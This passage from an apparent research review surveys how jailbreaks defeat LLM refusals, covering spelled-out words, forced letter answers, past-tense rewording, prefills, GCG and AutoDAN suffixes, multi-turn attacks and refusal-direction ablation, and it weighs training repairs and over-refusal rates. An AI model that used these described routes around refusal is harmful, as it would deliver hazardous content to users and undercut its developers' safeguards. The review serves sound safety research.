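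The researchers used attribution graphs, the kind of feature map that Wagle and colleagues compared, to estimate how each feature contributed to a particular output token. In the graph for the plain request, features for the weapon and for "make" together activated features for requests about making weapons. These activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to the first word of a refusal.

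Under the attack, those steps didn't happen in time. The model worked out each letter separately, and the letters combined only in the output, so the model had no internal representation of the whole word that could trigger a refusal before it wrote the word. Writing the word didn't trigger a refusal either, because the model still hadn't connected it with the instruction to make the weapon it named. The features for making the weapon became active only after the model had restated the request in its own words.

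By then, the model was in the middle of a sentence. The probability of switching to a refusal was about 5% just after the restatement and about 30% one word later, but then it stayed near zero until the sentence ended. When the next sentence began, features for harmful requests combined with features that mark the start of a sentence, and the model began to refuse.

Two kinds of intervention support this account. The model could refuse right after writing the word if the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon at that point. Features for the word in general never made refusal the most likely outcome, however strongly the researchers activated them. This suggests that the missing connection, rather than the missing word, had delayed the refusal. The attack also worked somewhat better when the prompt asked for an answer without punctuation, as we would expect if the model needs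 a sentence break to switch to refusing.

In a third intervention, the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence. When they also held the model's attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without first writing "However". When they let attention change, the model kept complying. Sentence breaks therefore seem to affect refusal through changes in attention, which the graphs leave out. The graphs also cover only active features, so they can't explain why a refusal feature stayed inactive.

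Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a failed version of the attack that only spaced out the letters of the word. They had expected it to fall between the plain request and the successful attack, but the model refused it more readily than the plain request. The graph contained no features specific to making the weapon. This suggested that the verb didn't matter, so they changed the request to ask how to detect the weapon. The model refused that harmless version too, wrongly describing it as a request about creating the weapon.

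Chen and Lindsey attribute the error to the pressure to finish a sentence consistently. The model had begun with words that signal a refusal, so a consistent ending had to name something to refuse, and making the weapon was a likely candidate. When they suppressed the refusal features, the model continued the same sentence with an accurate description of the request. The opening of an answer can therefore lead to an unnecessary refusal as well as to a harmful answer.

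They couldn't find out why the model began to refuse. When they traced back from the features for harmful requests, they mostly reached error nodes, which stand for the parts of the computation that the graph's features fail to capture. They suggest that the spaced-out word may have resembled attacks in the model's training, but they had no direct evidence, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Both analyses concern versions of one attack on one model, so they show that a refusal can fail or arise in these ways but don't measure how often this happens.

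### When the answer has to be one letter

An instruction about format can also determine the first token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The models almost never refused to choose an option, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time when they were open-ended. Llama also chose correctly about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused.

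To find the cause of the difference, the researchers tested parts of the multiple-choice prompt. They measured the probability that the answer would start with "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. With the question and options alone, the probability was about 50% on questions that Llama usually refused in open form. Adding a sentence that introduced the question as multiple choice left it at 34% to 52%. Adding an instruction to answer with only a letter cut it to about 5%, regardless of how they worded the instruction or whether they put it in the system message.

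An instruction to write a single letter would make "I" less likely on any question, so part of this fall comes from the model following the format. The activations suggest that something else also changed on Llama. Its activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the refusal direction for open-ended questions that it usually refused, but under 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, which is close to the value for harmless prompts. The difference was much smaller on Qwen.

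Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of "I" rose from less than 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect. They conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the probability was 50% without the format instruction, and switching off heads did not restore refusal in Qwen, so these heads can explain only a small part of the effect. Adding a fifth option for declining to answer would help show whether the instruction suppresses refusal or just leaves no way to express it.

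Whatever the mechanism, evaluators can learn from a high score on such a test that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge if asked an ordinary question.

### Does reasoning give a model time to decide?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign that four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, notice harm and change course in their written reasoning after beginning to comply. In principle, this could let a model escape the limits of a shallow refusal, because the reasoning comes before the answer the user sees.

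Probes trained on the activation at the first token of the reasoning could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself was almost useless for prediction. *First Token Matters* (2026) offers a likely reason. It found that reasoning tends to open with a word such as "Okay" whether or not the model eventually refuses, because the last layers favour these words over the beginnings of a refusal.

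Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at several points and had the model produce eight final answers from each. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. The text often appeared to switch between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but about 74% of these apparent switches came when at least 95% of the possible answers already agreed on whether to refuse.

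Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, reasoning had made three of the models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. Reasoning didn't make any of the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) reached the apparently opposite conclusion that reasoning influences refusal. They had four models each write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, many of them borderline, and then five answers following each piece. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning.

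These results are compatible, because it is easier to predict which prompts a model will refuse than to predict which of its repeated answers to one prompt will be refusals. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts, always answers another 45, and has an even chance of refusing each of the last ten, depending on its reasoning. A probe that recognises the 90 easy cases and guesses the other ten will be right 95% of the time before the reasoning starts, even though the reasoning decides all ten borderline cases.

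Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 prompts where the reasoning made the most difference. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, the first sentence of the reasoning often fixed the outcome. For one request, the model refused in all 15 attempts when that sentence described the task as someone else's question, but there was nearly full compliance when it described the task as a problem the model itself was working on. Other openings that presented the task as the model's own problem had mixed results, so who appears to be asking can't explain all of the difference. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

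In these cases, the opening of the reasoning had the same role as the opening of the answer in an ordinary chat model. GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually on whether to refuse. Its developers trained it to reason about safety policies, while the Llama model only learned to imitate another model's reasoning. This may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and design.

### Refusal in the activations and in the text

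A model's activations produce its reasoning, and the model then reads that reasoning as it writes the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these roles in the same Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered its activations away from refusal and either kept the original reasoning, removed it, or let the model write new reasoning. They also gave the model the new reasoning without steering.

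| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written under steering | 94% |
| No | Written under steering | 48% |

Steering and the changed reasoning each had a large effect on their own, and together they removed nearly all refusals. The interaction formula used for parts of an attack gives 94 − 39 − 48 + 0 = 7 points, so the two effects almost add up. This suggests that refusal in this model depends on both the activations and the text, and that changing one leaves much of the other's influence in place. (The figures for steering are the highest across the layers that the researchers tried, so they may be a little too high.)

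Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original reasoning actively restores refusal, because steering worked better when they removed the reasoning. The comparison lacks a control because they don't report how many requests the model answered with neither steering nor reasoning. A model used to reasoning first might refuse less without it, even with no steering.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that directional ablation increased harmful answers in all four of their models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Ablation also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Both studies suggest that a single direction accounts for less of refusal in models that reason before answering.

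### A late drop in some models

A strong refusal signal in the reasoning may not last until the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often complied with attacks, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning just before the answer. Better-protected models, such as Qwen3's reasoning version, showed little or no drop.

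The high scores before the drop may reflect the harmfulness of the request rather than an intention to refuse. The probe's training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harm. The sharp drop would then mark the point where activations stop reflecting the request and start reflecting the coming answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a similar change in chat models between the end of the request and the end of the template. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, could help distinguish these explanations.

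The interventions give better evidence that the last tokens matter. Yin and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads that contributed to the drop in the probe's score. When they suppressed about 3% of the heads, the attack success rate fell below 10% in models that had been vulnerable. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals.

A late drop can be consistent with the finding that the outcome is usually settled after a fifth of the reasoning, because an outcome can be predictable long before the step that produces it. If a model's closing tokens almost always suppress refusal for a certain kind of request, a probe could learn to recognise that kind of request at the start. It would then predict compliance from the early activations, even though an intervention at the end could still prevent it.

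## Does adding the missing training examples help against other attacks?

If a model answers some harmful requests because its safety training never covered them, adding the missing examples is an obvious repair. Researchers have tried this with past-tense requests, answers that start harmfully, unfinished sentences, alarming words and long conversations. The repairs usually work against the attack that prompted them. It is harder to tell whether the model has learned to respond to harm or only to recognise one more kind of prompt.

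An attack family that wasn't used to build or train the repair is a better test of this than new harmful requests reworded in the same way as the added examples. Those requests can't settle the question, because a model that had only learned to recognise the rewording would pass.

### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many models refused harmful requests but answered when asked how people had done the same thing in the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests 20 times, and counted a success if any version worked. GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when asked directly and at least one reworded version of 88% of them. Allowing 20 tries raised the success rate, which was 57% with a single try. With 20 tries, the rates were 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for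 Llama-3 8B.

Putting the requests in the future tense worked less well than putting them in the past tense, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history.

To close the gap, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, and mixed ordinary conversations into the training data. They then tested it on the other 50 requests and measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

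| Share of refusals in the added training data | Attack success rate, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

(The 74% appears to come from all 100 requests, not just the 50 in the test.) Every mixture had the same number of refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 900 to about 19,300. Over-refusal therefore depended heavily on how many ordinary conversations were mixed in with the refusals.

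The test used new requests but the same attack family, so it can't show whether the added training examples helped against other attacks, even ones that use the future tense. The over-refusal test also didn't separately measure refusals of harmless questions about history, which this training seems most likely to affect.

The past tense was still a weakness in late 2025. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 prompts about crime and misconduct in Nigeria, written in English and Hausa. The models gave safe answers to 40.0% of prompts in the present tense, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future. In English, GPT-5.1's rate of safe answers fell from 61.7% in the present tense to 16.7% in the past.

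Nobody outside the companies knows whether they added past-tense examples to these models' training. The low refusal rate in the present tense also suggests that models don't firmly refuse many of the prompts, some of which were about cheating in exams. And a question about how students cheated five years ago is arguably less harmful than a request for instructions. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that tense still affects refusals than of how large the effect is.

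### Answers that turn back to refusal

Qi and colleagues' repair addressed safety training that reaches only the first few tokens of an answer. For a request *x* and a harmful answer *h* whose first token is *h*₁,

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can make the whole answer very unlikely just by making its first token unlikely, even if the second factor is still 1.

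Qi and colleagues therefore trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on recovery examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They built these from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model to reproduce its original answers to harmless instructions, so that it wouldn't lose other skills.

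| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix from an automated search (GCG), two test sets | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, two test sets | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The training examples included neither the suffixes nor the altered sampling settings, so the repair did transfer to other kinds of attack. But both attacks work largely by getting the model past an opening refusal, which is the weakness the examples addressed. Some of the gain may also come from extra safety training of any kind, since half of the training cases were ordinary refusals. The model's general usefulness fell slightly. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge, dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

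In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two newer models in the same way and tested them on a wider range of attacks, including AutoDAN, which searches automatically for fluent attack prompts, and conversations that build up to a harmful request.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after |
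|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 54.7% | 7.1% | 34.6% | 1.0% |
| GCG suffix | 30.7% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 15.6% |
| AutoDAN | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Several messages | 52.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 50.5% |

The repair hardly helped against attacks spread over several messages. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no long conversations. Their own method, which also trains the model to make harmful answers less likely, lowered the success rate of these attacks to 44.7% on Llama and 34.7% on Gemma.

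The protection also weakens as the prefill gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, started answers with 500 tokens of harmful text. Across four sets of requests, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training helped a lot but still left about half of the attacks working. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions then cut refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

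They found no benefit against AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time on the repaired Gemma-2-9B and 92% on the original. This seems to contradict the fall from 9.8% to 2.0% on Gemma-2-2B, but the success rates on the two original models, 92% and 9.8%, are so far apart that the tests probably differed in more than model size.

The training's effect on over-refusal is unclear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues report almost no change on XSTest, from 40.9% to 39.6% on Llama and from 42.2% to 40.0% on Gemma. Those starting rates are surprisingly high, given that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues measured 14.0% for the original Gemma-2-9B. If the higher rates include XSTest's harmful questions, which make up 44% of the full set, they are a poor measure of over-refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that recovery training lowered the rate slightly on Gemma-2-9B, to 12.8%, but increased over-refusal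 on Llama-2.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning. Half of its training examples start with misleading reasoning that favours complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, so the model has to learn to recover from both too little caution and too much. But the same procedure produced the misleading openings for training and testing, so the prefill test covers only new examples of the same kind.

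### Unfinished prompts

Training a model on some members of an attack family may not protect it even against the others. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that break off mid-sentence. They found that models tend to finish the sentence before refusing, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. To fix this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse immediately on 1,000 unfinished prompts of three types, then tested it on those types and several others, using a different set of harmful requests.

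The training clearly improved the model's responses to one of the attack types in the training data and barely changed its responses to the others. Responses to one type left out of the data also improved, but for most of the other omitted types, the model gave more harmful answers and wrote more before refusing. The training helped more with complete requests, which it hadn't targeted, than with unfinished ones.

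Kim, Park and Choi suggest that the model learned to treat distinctive wording as a cue for refusal. Wording that is also common in harmless text would not work as a cue, which could explain why some types didn't improve even though the model had trained on them.

Most of the changes on attack types not used in training were small, and the scoring makes small changes hard to trust. The judge scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, with scores up to 0.2 meaning no harmful content. The researchers counted any score above 0 as a successful attack, so an answer with no harmful content could count as a success. The evidence that training failed to protect against these other attack types is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the model more vulnerable to them.

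The repair backfired more clearly on Qwen3-4B, which refused sooner but also gave harmful answers more often and wrote lower-quality text. Kim, Park and Choi point out that this model usually handles a harmful request by reinterpreting it safely, so training it to refuse abruptly may have disrupted a response that already worked. They don't report over-refusal for either trained model.

### How a word becomes a cue for refusal

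The training answers can also teach a model the wrong cue. *Refuse without Refusal* divides a typical refusal into a stock phrase, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Its diagnosis concerns over-refusal rather than a particular attack. The researchers trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

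| Form of the training answers | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal phrase and rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Neutral stock phrase and rationale | 44% | 2% |
| Stock refusal phrase only | 48% | 3% |
| Varied refusal phrases and rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 4% |

The neutral phrase just thanked the user for asking, yet it did almost as much damage as an explicit refusal.

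Leaving out the stock phrase slightly weakened refusals on a second set of harmful requests, where the share answered rose from 2% to 6%. On four benchmarks that include attacks and weren't part of the training data, the average attack success rate was 20% without the phrase and 21% with it. The change reduced over-refusal and left resistance to held-out attacks about the same.

To see how a model comes to associate a word with refusal, the researchers chose five keywords and trained five more versions of the model, one for each keyword. Every version saw the same 256 harmful requests, but the stock phrase appeared only in the answers to the roughly 51 requests that contained that version's keyword. The other answers gave just a rationale. The researchers then tested each version on 50 harmless questions per keyword. The table shows the share of questions answered. Its third column averages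 the four versions that attached the phrase to a different keyword.

| Keyword in the harmless question | No stock phrases in training | Phrase attached to another keyword | Phrase attached to this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Some of these differences are small, and a gap of 6 points is only three questions. The fall for "money" also came mostly from having stock phrases in the training data, whichever keyword they went with. But for every keyword, the version with the phrase attached to that keyword had the lowest rate of the five. If the choice of keyword made no difference, the chance of this happening for all five would be 1 in 5⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

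This counterfactual test changes the training data instead of a prompt. Every version used the same requests, all harmful, so harm could not predict which answers would open with the stock phrase, but the keyword did, and the models learned to use it. In ordinary safety data, harm and alarming words both predict a refusal phrase, and the words are probably easier to learn. A harmless question containing an alarming word can then trigger the phrase, and with it a refusal.

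### Harmless requests with the same words

One way to break the link between alarming words and refusal is to train the model on helpful answers to harmless requests that contain those words. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning models in *DeShortcut-Align*. They also concluded that refusals depend on the chat template, because safety-trained models answered more harmful requests without it.

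To find the words that mattered, they masked each token of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's refusal changed. For token *i* of a request *x*, the sensitivity is

*s*(*i*) = | average over *t* of [ln *P*(*y*ₜ | *x* with token *i* masked) − ln *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*)] |,

where each *y*ₜ is a token of the refusal, and both probabilities also depend on the model's earlier reasoning and the preceding tokens of the refusal. They averaged this score over three versions of the template. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests that used the highest-scoring words, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote helpful answers to them.

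To reduce the model's dependence on the template, Liu and colleagues trained it to give the same safe answers with its attention to the template's tokens blocked. They applied both changes to supervised fine-tuning and to reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Attack success rates are averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, and over-refusal rates over three sets of harmless ones.

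| Training | Attack success with template | Attack success without template | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 22.6% | 48.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the repair | 13.9% | 17.5% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the repair | 2.9% | 6.6% | 31.0% |

The large fall in over-refusal is the repair's clearest success. The improvement on the template is less certain. Liu and colleagues measure it by the gap between the rates with and without the template, which shrank from 6.5 to 3.6 points under reinforcement learning. But the rate without the template stayed at 6.6%, so the gap shrank only because the model did worse with the template. The results were better on a 14-billion-parameter model, where the repair lowered the rate without a template from 12.1% to 8.7%, and on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered that rate from 13.9% to 7.1%.

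Each half of the repair, used alone, fixed only its intended problem. Under reinforcement learning, adding the harmless requests cut over-refusal to 28.7% but nearly doubled the template gap, to 12.9 points. Blocking attention to the template cut the gap to 2.6 points but left over-refusal at 70.0%. A model that loses one shortcut may therefore rely more on another.

Fine-tuning on harmless requests built around the high-scoring words lowered over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%. In a control that used randomly chosen words instead, over-refusal fell to 35.3%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from adding harmless requests of this kind, regardless of the words chosen. The random words harmed safety more, with an attack success rate of 19.8% compared with 14.1% for the high-scoring words.

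Liu and colleagues also tested three held-out attacks: GCG, and PAIR and TAP, which both use a language model to keep rewriting a request until it works. The repair lowered the attacks' average success rate from 17.3% to 8.3% under fine-tuning, and from 7.3% to 2.3% under reinforcement learning. The rate for RealSafe-R1, an earlier model without this repair, was 6.3%, lower than for the repaired fine-tuned model. These results show that the benefit extends beyond the cues the repair targeted, but three attacks are too few to establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their model evaluates harmful intent and doesn't depend on another shortcut.

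### Writing down a decision first

Recovery examples are meant to spread safety training deeper into the answer. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the opening's strong influence. The model starts each turn by assessing what the user wants, then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on conversations from five families of multi-message attack, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. They knew in advance which conversations were harmful, so they didn't need a judge. The model earned a reward if the decision in its last turn was correct and a reply followed it. Without the second condition, it could have earned the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. Another version used a classifier to judge the reply and let the model redirect the user safely instead of refusing.

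Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models in the ordinary way on safe answers in the same conversations, which helps separate the effect of the added examples from the effect of the new method. The table compares the results with those of the version that needed no judge. MultiBreak, CoSafe and MHJ are sets of multi-message attacks that were not in the training data, and people wrote the attacks in MHJ.

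| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Llama-3.1-8B: fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B: new method | Qwen3-8B: original | Qwen3-8B: fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AdvBench | 45.5% | 30.6% | 1.2% | 50.8% | 40.1% | 2.9% |
| Attack success, MultiBreak | 40.2% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 50.4% | 2.4% |
| Attack success, CoSafe | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 11.5% | 0.7% |
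| Attack success, MHJ | 62.0% | 44.9% | 41.5% | 77.7% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 17.6% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 40.9% | 56.8% |

The added examples helped against all three held-out sets even with ordinary fine-tuning, and the new method usually helped much more. The written decision seems essential. When the researchers removed it but kept the assessment, the data and the judge-based reward, Llama did worse on every set of attacks, and on MHJ it did worse than before any training.

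The human-written attacks in MHJ were the hardest to stop, although they may not have been entirely new to the model, because two of the five training families use tactics from the 2024 study that produced MHJ. On Llama, the new method did only slightly better on MHJ than fine-tuning did, so most of the gain there could have come from the training examples.

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but over-refusal roughly doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen. Comparing the changes in log-odds can show whether a model has become better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse. On Llama, the log-odds of a safe answer to an MHJ attack rose by 0.83, while the log-odds of refusing a harmless prompt rose by 0.84 on XSTest and 1.02 on XSB. A general increase in refusal could therefore account for all of the improvement on MHJ, but not on MultiBreak, where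 the log-odds of a safe answer rose by 2.95. On Qwen, the rise on MHJ was 2.36, compared with 1.53 and 1.96 on the harmless prompts, which suggests the model got slightly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

All of these attacks followed fixed scripts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, and such attackers could target the written decision.

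## Does training on the model's internal signals help against other attacks?

Repairs that added training examples worked best against attacks that resembled those examples, so developers had to know which attacks to expect. Some researchers instead change the model's activations during training. If very different attacks all weaken the same internal signal, developers can weaken that signal themselves and train the model to refuse anyway, without writing any attacks.

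### Refusing with the usual signal removed

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, turned this idea into a method called ReFAT. They first checked whether different attacks share an effect. Using 400 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, they ran four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: GCG suffixes, PAIR's repeated rewriting, AutoDAN's fluent prompts and a fixed set of human-written templates. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the change in activations from the plain request to the attacked version. In all three models, this average change pointed away from refusal much more than chance would predict.

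Yu, Do and colleagues then reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on plain harmful requests, and the success rates of all four attacks fell sharply. This doesn't prove that the attacks worked by weakening that component, because pushing the model towards refusal could stop any attack. They also report that the reset hardly affected general ability, which is surprising, since raising this component made models in other studies refuse harmless requests. Their table labels the intervention as removal, so they may have tested general ability after removing the component instead of restoring it.

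ReFAT calculates its refusal feature at the last token of the user's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations there group by whether the request is harmful, so the feature may largely reflect harmfulness rather than refusal.

The training has four steps:

1. Every four updates, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests at random and calculate the difference between their average activations at each layer.
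2. Give the model harmful requests, and half the time subtract this difference from its activations in roughly the last three quarters of its layers.
3. Train the model to refuse with and without the subtraction.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests helpfully, with no subtraction.

For a harmful request *x* and a refusal *y*, the quantity that training reduces is

−½ ln *P*(*y* | *x*, signal removed) − ½ ln *P*(*y* | *x*).

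To make the first term small, the model has to find other evidence that the request is harmful. Nothing is removed when the finished model is in use.

Ordinary refusal training is a useful comparison because it used the same data without the subtraction. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three judges, and the share of harmless XSTest questions each model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal direction removed | Harmless questions answered |
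|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
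| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

Adding more refusal examples barely reduced GCG's success rate on any model, while the subtraction cut it by more than half. The subtraction didn't increase over-refusal on XSTest, but the training data included 150 other XSTest questions, so this is a weak test of how the models treat unfamiliar harmless requests.

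The training data contained no attack prompts. But Yu, Do and colleagues had already used all four of the table's prompt attacks in their diagnosis, so none of them is a held-out attack family. Some GCG prompts that still worked on Llama made it answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu, Do and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to calculate the direction were too uniform in language and style.

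### Does refusal spread to other parts of the model?

ReFAT's developers decide in advance which signal to remove. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change to the activations, and the model learns to refuse despite it. If *h* is an activation and ε is a change no longer than a set limit, the aim is

min over the model's weights of [ max over ε of −ln *P*(refusal | *x*, *h* + ε) ].

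In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B. They compared activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences after this training, compared with 54% in the original chat model. One might expect the training to spread refusal over more directions instead, since the search will attack any single direction that the model relies on.

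Abbas and colleagues also removed each model's own refusal direction and gave it 520 harmful requests. The retrained model refused 16.9% and the original 20.4%. They conclude that the training made the model more vulnerable to this intervention, but the 3.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. The results are better evidence that the training didn't help than that it made the model more vulnerable. They didn't test prompt attacks. Yu, Do and colleagues' results suggest that protection against those can improve without refusal spreading. In their tests, GCG attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time against a version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, a lower rate than against ReFAT, but the model still answered 45.0% of requests when they removed its refusal direction.

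In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to spread refusal through the model by removing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. They also trained on recovery examples, in which the response turns to a refusal after 20 to 25 tokens. Unlike Yu, Do and colleagues, they calculated the direction only once, because they found that recalculating it during training caused instability. They report that their method, DeepRefusal, lowered attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. The training had simulated two of these attacks, prefilling and removal of the refusal direction.

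Another approach spreads refusal over more attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each head's output lay along the refusal direction for 50 harmful requests, then switched off the highest-scoring heads. In one example, Llama-3-8B began to give detailed harmful answers with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off. Attacks also reduced the combined contribution of the top eight heads, although different attacks weakened different ones.

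It is less clear that refusal depends on only a few heads. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off up to 20 heads that appeared important for safety changed at most one refusal in each of three models. The two studies chose heads differently. Both results could be right if refusal depends on a few dozen heads that can partly replace one another.

To make refusals depend on more heads, Huang and colleagues trained four models on their responses to 256 harmful instructions, each time switching off a random set of heads, half of them on average. They left every head on for harmless instructions. Before the training, the attacks they tested produced harmful answers for 38% to 100% of requests. Afterwards, the rates were at most 2% on three models, but one version of AutoDAN still succeeded 21% of the time on Qwen2-7B. Over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts changed by no more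 than about 2.5 percentage points on any model.

These are large improvements, but Huang and colleagues compare the trained models only with the originals, not with a version trained on the same data with all its heads on, so we can't tell how much the random switching contributed. They also tested the models on the same attacks they used in the diagnosis, so this study doesn't include a held-out attack family either.

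### Three attacks and two signals
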